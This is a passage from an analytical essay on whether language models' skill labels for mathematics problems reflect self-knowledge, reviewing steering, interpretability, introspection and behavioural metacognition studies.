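It is also unclear how much the choice of direction matters. For Llama, 16 of the 20 ends gave a higher MATH-500 score than random solutions, and the average over all 20 was 2.7 points higher. Each direction splits the whole pool between its two ends, so both ends should beat a random half only if a more uniform set helps by itself or the random score was unusually low. GPT-5 had described the best end as "speculative, ad hoc reasoning", which is not an obvious skill to teach. Kang and colleagues' pilot scores are also from MATH-500, so picking the best of 20 ends may have favoured one that suited this test.

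The directions don't seem to have to come from the model being trained either. Averaged over the three tests, Qwen2.5 3B scored 50.6 per cent with its own directions and 50.8 with Llama's, compared with 47.4 for random solutions. (The paper also lists the scores for Llama's directions under one of Qwen's, so the two may be swapped, but they are nearly equal.) This makes it harder to argue that the gain comes from one model's particular internal workings.

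The activations seem to contain information that is hard to get from the text alone. When Kang and colleagues instead split the pool into two groups by embedding similarity, Llama scored 30.5 and 41.25 per cent on MATH-500, no better than with random solutions.

### Steering answers

Researchers can also use a direction without further training by steering, which means adding a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model writes its answer. When Kang and colleagues steered Llama towards symbolic calculus, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 41.4 to 43.1 per cent. The share of problems it solved at least once in eight attempts rose from 71.0 to 75.8 per cent, an increase of about 1.7 standard errors.

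Steering the model the opposite way also raised the eight-attempt score, by up to 3.2 points. Part of the benefit may therefore come from slightly disturbing the activations, regardless of which skill the direction represents. Steering in a random direction would test this.

Kang and colleagues argue that human-readable skills can't support steering. But researchers could compute a steering direction for a label by subtracting the average activations for other problems from the average for problems with that label. Existing steering methods similarly build directions from contrasting examples. If steering with the `modular_arithmetic` direction helped mainly on problems with that label, that would be evidence that the label corresponds to something the model uses.

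### What would connect a label to the computation?

A defender of skill labels can reply that they were never meant to describe individual neurons. If one pupil works out 36 + 59 as 36 + 60 − 1 and another carries, a teacher can correctly label both pupils' work as addition. Similarly, `modular_arithmetic` might correctly name the kind of problem and the general approach without specifying how the model finds a remainder.

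This reply makes the label compatible with almost any mechanism, so it needs separate evidence that the label describes the model as well as the problem. Finding that the model relies on the same internal features for problems with the same label, even when worded differently, would be evidence of this.

There is some evidence that the named skills match what happens inside the model for basic operations. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) gave three Llama 3 models the same calculations as symbols, word problems and Python code. They identified the most influential neurons separately for each format and found a small set that all three shared.

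The researchers also looked at calculations that a model got right in one format and wrong in another. Copying the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one corrected more than 97 per cent of the mistakes in addition and subtraction. They infer that the failures came from the state of the shared neurons and not from a different mechanism. But these neurons are in the later layers, where the answer is already partly formed, so the copied activations may simply have contained the correct answer.

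Researchers could extend this approach to the skill catalogue. They would vary skill and wording separately, as in the proposed test with the tree-planting question, but record which features are active while the model solves each problem. If the label reflects the computation, problems that share only a label should activate more of the same features than problems that share only wording. Suppressing the features shared by problems with one label should then reduce accuracy on those problems much more than on equally difficult problems with other labels.

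Any comparison between named skills and the model's features would depend on the level of detail. The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 helps with 36 + 59 but not with 31 + 52, although both are addition. Conversely, `modular_arithmetic` may share most of its features with ordinary division. The arithmetic studies also examined how a model produces a single number, while a solution to a MATH problem can run to hundreds of words, only some of which involve the named skill.

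## Is naming the skill a problem needs a form of self-knowledge?

Nobody outside OpenAI can trace GPT-4's activations as Anthropic did with Claude's. Didolkar and colleagues took a more direct approach to finding out what the model knows about its own thinking: "Just go ahead and ask it!" Their case for treating the skill names as self-knowledge goes roughly like this:

1. GPT-4 can name a skill for each problem and group the names into a catalogue.
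2. The names look sensible to people.
3. GPT-4 solves more problems when the names determine which worked examples it sees.
4. The names are therefore "meaningful and relevant to the LLM's reasoning processes".
5. Mathematical skills count as metacognitive knowledge.
6. GPT-4 therefore has metacognitive knowledge.

In their abstract, they claim only to give evidence for the conclusion. Later in the paper, they say more firmly that the skills are "a representation of the metacognitive knowledge of the LLM". The fifth step is a stipulation. On the poster, they write "We consider skills in mathematics as metacognitive knowledge" and give no argument for it.

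The argument is most persuasive as an inference to the best explanation. GPT-4 could have sorted the problems in many ways, such as by length or by the objects they mention. The grouping it produced picked out examples that help GPT-4, even compared with other examples from the same subject. Perhaps GPT-4 groups problems together because it would solve them in similar ways. Its catalogue would then roughly describe how it does mathematics. Didolkar and colleagues add that GPT-4 improved when given its own labels, which suggests that it had useful knowledge that an ordinary prompt left unused.

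The first three steps are fairly well supported on MATH, apart from some odd labels such as `calculus` for a tangent problem. The fourth and fifth are harder to defend.

### Knowledge of the problem or of the solver?

The names might help simply because they describe the problems accurately. People sorted MATH into subjects two years before GPT-4 came out, so if examples from the right subject help GPT-4, that doesn't show that these people knew how GPT-4 solves problems.

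One of the examples on the poster is to find the greatest common divisor of 56 and 98, and the skill listed is "Greatest Common Divisor (GCD)". There are at least two good ways to solve it:

- **Factorizing:** 56 is 2 × 2 × 2 × 7 and 98 is 2 × 7 × 7. They share one 2 and one 7, so the answer is 14.
- **Euclid's method:** Dividing 98 by 56 leaves 42, dividing 56 by 42 leaves 14, and dividing 42 by 14 leaves nothing, so the answer is 14.

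The label is correct for both, but it mostly restates the question and doesn't indicate which one a particular solver would use.

A statement about a solver has to be one that could be true of one solver and false of another. In another problem on the poster, a block of clay measures 6 by 2 by 1 inches, and the task is to find how many blocks someone must unwrap to make a cylinder 7 inches high and 4 inches across. The cylinder's volume is 28π, or about 88 cubic inches, and each block has 12. That makes 7.3 blocks, so the answer is 8. Compare three things that a model might output about this problem:

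- The problem requires calculating volumes.
- I would divide the cylinder's volume by the volume of one block.
- I am likely to forget to round up.

The model's label, `volume_calculation`, is equivalent to the first statement, which is true no matter who solves the problem. The second is a prediction about method, and researchers could compare it with the solution the model then writes. The third is a prediction about error, and they could compare it with the model's record on similar problems. Didolkar and colleagues asked only for statements of the first kind.

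They cite an earlier method, Ask-LLM, as a notable example of metacognition in language models. It has a model judge training data by answering "Is this a good training datapoint for an LLM?" The answers are surprisingly helpful, but the question is about language models in general, so an engineer who had trained a few could answer it too.

### The meaning used in education

Didolkar and colleagues could reply that metacognitive knowledge has never meant only knowledge of oneself. Flavell included knowledge of tasks when he divided it into categories in 1979, and Didolkar and colleagues extend metacognition to "learning-relevant properties of information or data" in their introduction. Teachers have good reason to use the term this way, because a pupil may be able to calculate remainders and still not notice that a problem about last digits calls for them. Noticing this is a separate ability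 that a teacher can help a pupil develop.

A recent survey, *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), divides the subject differently but allows the same reply. It splits metacognitive knowledge into what people know about themselves as learners (declarative), how they apply strategies (procedural), and when and why a strategy is appropriate (conditional). The label `modular_arithmetic` on a last-digit problem comes close to conditional knowledge. The ability is also not trivial, since Llama-2 70B could not name skills sensibly and Mixtral could not group them.

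This reply is enough to defend the modest claim that GPT-4 knows a good deal about what mathematics problems require and that this knowledge helps solve them. But the abstract defines metacognitive knowledge more narrowly, as people's "intuitive knowledge of their own thinking and reasoning processes", and the poster's definition is similar. A reader of the abstract would therefore understand the conclusion in this narrow sense, although the evidence supports the broader one.

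A pupil who recognizes the type of problem can also decide to look up an example. But in the experiment, GPT-4 picked a label because the prompt told it to, and the researchers then supplied the examples, so it never had to judge whether it needed help. When Su and colleagues left a similar decision to the models, they opened skill texts about as often for tasks they could already solve as for tasks they couldn't.

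In their survey, Liu and colleagues class the 2024 study under "task-specific" measures and findings, alongside work on essay writing and knowledge editing. They don't list it under introspection, which they discuss separately as knowledge that comes from a model's internal states and that outside observers can't access. The survey deliberately covers almost everything researchers have called metacognition, so Liu and colleagues don't endorse the stronger reading by including the study. Overall, they conclude that language models "are not yet capable of robust metacognition".

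### Do a model's labels help that model most?

Philosophers use the term "privileged access" for self-knowledge that an outside observer with the same evidence would lack. If GPT-4's labels reflect such knowledge, they should help GPT-4 more than equally good labels from another model would. To test this, several models would have to label the problems, and each model would then have to solve them with every set of labels.

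The published results for MATH fill only part of this grid. The scores are for one attempt per problem, and the last row gives the results with topic-matched examples, where people did the sorting:

| Who sorted the problems | GPT-4 solves | GPT-3.5 solves | Mixtral solves |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 53.9 | not reported | 28.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 51.9 | not reported | not reported |
| Mixtral | not reported | not reported | not reported |
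| People (seven subjects) | 50.3 | not reported | 26.1 |

Three of the nine combinations of models have a score. GPT-3.5 solved GSM8K problems with skill-matched examples, probably using GPT-4's labels, but there is no score with its own labels for comparison. Mixtral could not build its own catalogue, but it could have sorted the problems into GPT-4's, which would have tested part of its labelling.

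GPT-4's 2-point advantage with its own labels could mean that they suit GPT-4 in particular or that they are better for every solver. A simple model separates the two explanations. Write A(L, S) for the accuracy of solver S with labels from model L, and suppose that

A(L, S) = c + q(L) + a(S) + δ, with δ included only when L and S are the same model

Here c is a constant, q(L) is the general quality of the labels, a(S) is the ability of the solver, and δ is the extra benefit of using one's own labels. For two models, 1 and 2, the quality and ability terms cancel in the following comparison:

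[A(1, 1) − A(2, 1)] − [A(1, 2) − A(2, 2)] = 2δ

The first bracket is the advantage of model 1's labels when model 1 solves the problems, and the second is their advantage when model 2 does. For GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the first bracket is 2 points and the second is unknown.

Suppose GPT-3.5 scored 36 per cent with GPT-4's labels and 34 per cent with its own. GPT-4's labels would then be 2 points better for both solvers, and δ would be 0. If GPT-3.5 instead scored 37 per cent with its own labels, each model would do better with its own labels, and δ would be half of 2 − (−1), or 1.5 points. Without GPT-3.5's two missing scores, we can't tell whether the published 2-point gap has anything to do with self-knowledge.

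The last row of the grid allows a rough version of the test. Compared with sorting by subject, GPT-4's labels raised its own score by 3.6 points and Mixtral's score by 2.3. We would expect a difference in this direction if labeling drew on self-knowledge, but the difference is 1.3 points and its standard error is also about 1.3. The two experiments also differed in other ways, since GPT-4 saw eight examples per problem and Mixtral four, and GPT-4 sampled its words more randomly, at a temperature of 1.0 compared with 0.2.

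A full test would need more data than the original experiments. With four runs of 5,000 problems and accuracies near 50 per cent, the standard error of the comparison is about 1.4 points. The benefit δ would have to be at least 1.4 points to reach two standard errors, which is a lot to expect when the labels' total gain over sorting by subject was 3.6 points. It would help to make several attempts at each problem and to choose two models of similar ability from different developers. Similar ability matters because a weak solver may gain less from any set of labels, and the simple model above does not include this effect.

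Even if a model clearly benefited from its own labels, this would not prove that it has self-knowledge. The model might group problems by features that also influence how it solves them, without representing anything about itself. A positive result would still make self-knowledge more plausible, and a δ near zero would remove the main reason to believe in it.

### What transfer means for the argument

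Didolkar and colleagues count the gain for Mixtral as a further success, and it is one for anyone who wants useful labels. But it complicates the claim about self-knowledge, because labels that also help Mixtral can't depend on facts peculiar to GPT-4.

A defender could answer that the two models learned from similar text and probably share many skills. Someone who discovers a good way to memorize names has learned something about their own memory, even if the method also helps other people. This is a fair reply, so transfer doesn't refute the claim. But if the labels accurately describe the problems, that is enough to explain why they help both models, without assuming that they also describe GPT-4. Labels that helped only GPT-4 would be much better evidence of self-knowledge, though they would be less useful.

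The same difficulty arises when the procedure is applied to other kinds of task. On the poster, Didolkar and colleagues use skill-matched examples to improve a model's replies to ordinary requests. When asked for help with "networking at work", the model said it didn't understand the phrase if it had been given standard examples, but listed tips if it had been given skill-matched ones. The skill here is a property of the request, and a person could have identified it.

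Later studies come closer to describing a solver's own strengths and weaknesses, but the solver doesn't write the description. In *AdaptMI+*, GPT-4o-mini names the skills that a small model lacks, much as a teacher could after marking a pupil's homework. To test whether the small model has privileged access to its own weaknesses, researchers could ask it to name them and see whether its list predicts its errors better than GPT-4o-mini's list does.

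### Experiments that test self-access

Binder, Chua and colleagues test this comparison experimentally in *Looking Inward* (2024). They ask a model to predict some property of its response to a hypothetical prompt, then give it the prompt and check the prediction. A second model, fine-tuned on the same facts about the first model's behaviour, tries to predict the same properties. The first model did better at predicting itself, and the researchers conclude that it has privileged access to some information about itself.

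Skill labelling lacks both parts of this design. No fact about GPT-4 could prove a label wrong, and no other observer who has studied GPT-4's behaviour tries to match its performance. Both would be easy to add. Researchers could train GPT-4 and another model on records of which problems GPT-4 had solved and how, then have each predict GPT-4's method on new problems.

Self-prediction can also succeed without much insight. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews these experiments and accepts that models predict themselves better than they predict other models. It attributes this to each model's access to the concepts it learned in training, and finds no demonstration that models are explicitly aware of how they process information. It also describes an experiment by Laine and colleagues that resembles the greatest-common-divisor problem. Each model had to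 predict which of two equally applicable decision rules it would use, and all the models did only marginally better than chance.

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song et al., 2025) found no evidence of introspection in the openly available models it tested. Grammar is a convenient subject because researchers can measure a model's knowledge of it in two ways. They can read the model's probabilities directly, which might be much higher for "the keys are on the table" than for "the keys is on the table", or they can ask the model which sentence is grammatical. A correct answer doesn't establish introspection, since any model that knows English could give it. The answer has to reflect that particular model's probabilities, including where they differ from those of similar models. Correct skill labels don't establish introspection either, because a model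 can produce them from general knowledge.

*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) sets out the comparison with particular care. Its authors had four models write sentences at low or high temperatures, then had a model judge which setting had produced each sentence. There were three conditions:

- the model that wrote the sentence judges its own temperature;
- the same model makes the judgement as a separate prediction, from the prompt and the sentence;
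- a different model makes that prediction from the same prompt and sentence.

GPT-4 could name the method it used straight after solving a problem, or from a copy of its solution in a new conversation, and another model could do the same from the copy. If GPT-4 is no more accurate straight after solving the problem than the other model is, it is probably working from the text, as the other model must. With a long written solution, accuracy might be equal in all three conditions because the method is on the page. Problems with one-word answers would be more revealing. For 36 + 59, Claude described carrying, which was absent from its traced computation. The original labelling procedure doesn't include even the first condition, because GPT-4 labels each problem without having solved it.

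### Tests based on behaviour

Ackerman (2026), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, tests models with methods that psychologists developed for animals. He does not ask models about themselves, because a model can produce a convincing self-description from its training text. He recorded how each of 17 models normally answered a set of science and factual questions, then tested the models with two games based on those questions.

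In the Delegate Game, the model and a simulated teammate each answer 50 questions, and the model sees how often the teammate was right. For each new question, the model then either answers or passes it to the teammate, aiming to maximize the team's score. A model that can detect its own uncertainty should answer the questions it would get right and pass the others to the teammate.

It could also do well by passing on questions that look hard for anyone. Ackerman controls for this with partial correlation, which measures how closely two things vary together after removing the part that a third explains. With one control, the formula is

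r(x, y | z) = [r(x, y) − r(x, z) r(y, z)] / √[(1 − r(x, z)²)(1 − r(y, z)²)]

If the model's choice to answer correlates at 0.4 with whether it had answered correctly before, and each of these correlates at 0.5 with how easy the question looks, the partial correlation controlling for how easy the question looks is (0.4 − 0.25) ÷ 0.75, or 0.2. Half of the apparent self-knowledge would then have come from how easy the question looks.

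Ackerman's highest partial correlations were about 0.3 to 0.5 and varied between sets of questions. He concludes that the models have a limited but real ability to detect and act on their own confidence. The models also relied heavily on surface cues, sometimes in place of any internal signal. A skill label is one such cue. A model that labels a problem `circular_permutation_combinatorics` may have learned that language models often fail at such problems, and could pass the problem on without using its own confidence.

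The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can predict its own answer. The model is told that its previous answer to a multiple-choice question was wrong and has to choose a different one without seeing that answer. To avoid repeating itself, it must work out what it would have answered. In a control condition, the model is told only that its answer was lost, so changing answers more often than in the control suggests self-prediction.

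A model could also change its answer by choosing at random, by picking something implausible, or by adding noise to its choice. Ackerman checked for signs of each strategy. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini showed self-prediction that these strategies couldn't explain on both sets of questions, and the effects were modest. He can't rule out that developers trained some models on facts about their own abilities.

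Researchers could adapt the Delegate Game to skill labels by letting a model request worked examples for a limited number of problems. A model with self-knowledge should request them for problems it would otherwise fail, even among problems with the same label. In *AdaptMI*, a separate reward model is used to select which problems get examples.

How well a model can report on its own processing may also depend on the task and the model. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025) write in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations* that models can sometimes report the strategies they actually use and at other times fail to recognize them. Liu and colleagues describe experiments by Cash and Oppenheimer in which GPT-5 could report how much weight it gave different factors in a decision about as accurately as people can, while GPT-4o could not. The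 GPT-4 model that built the skill catalogue is older than both, so its results can't settle whether a current model could describe how it solves a mathematics problem.
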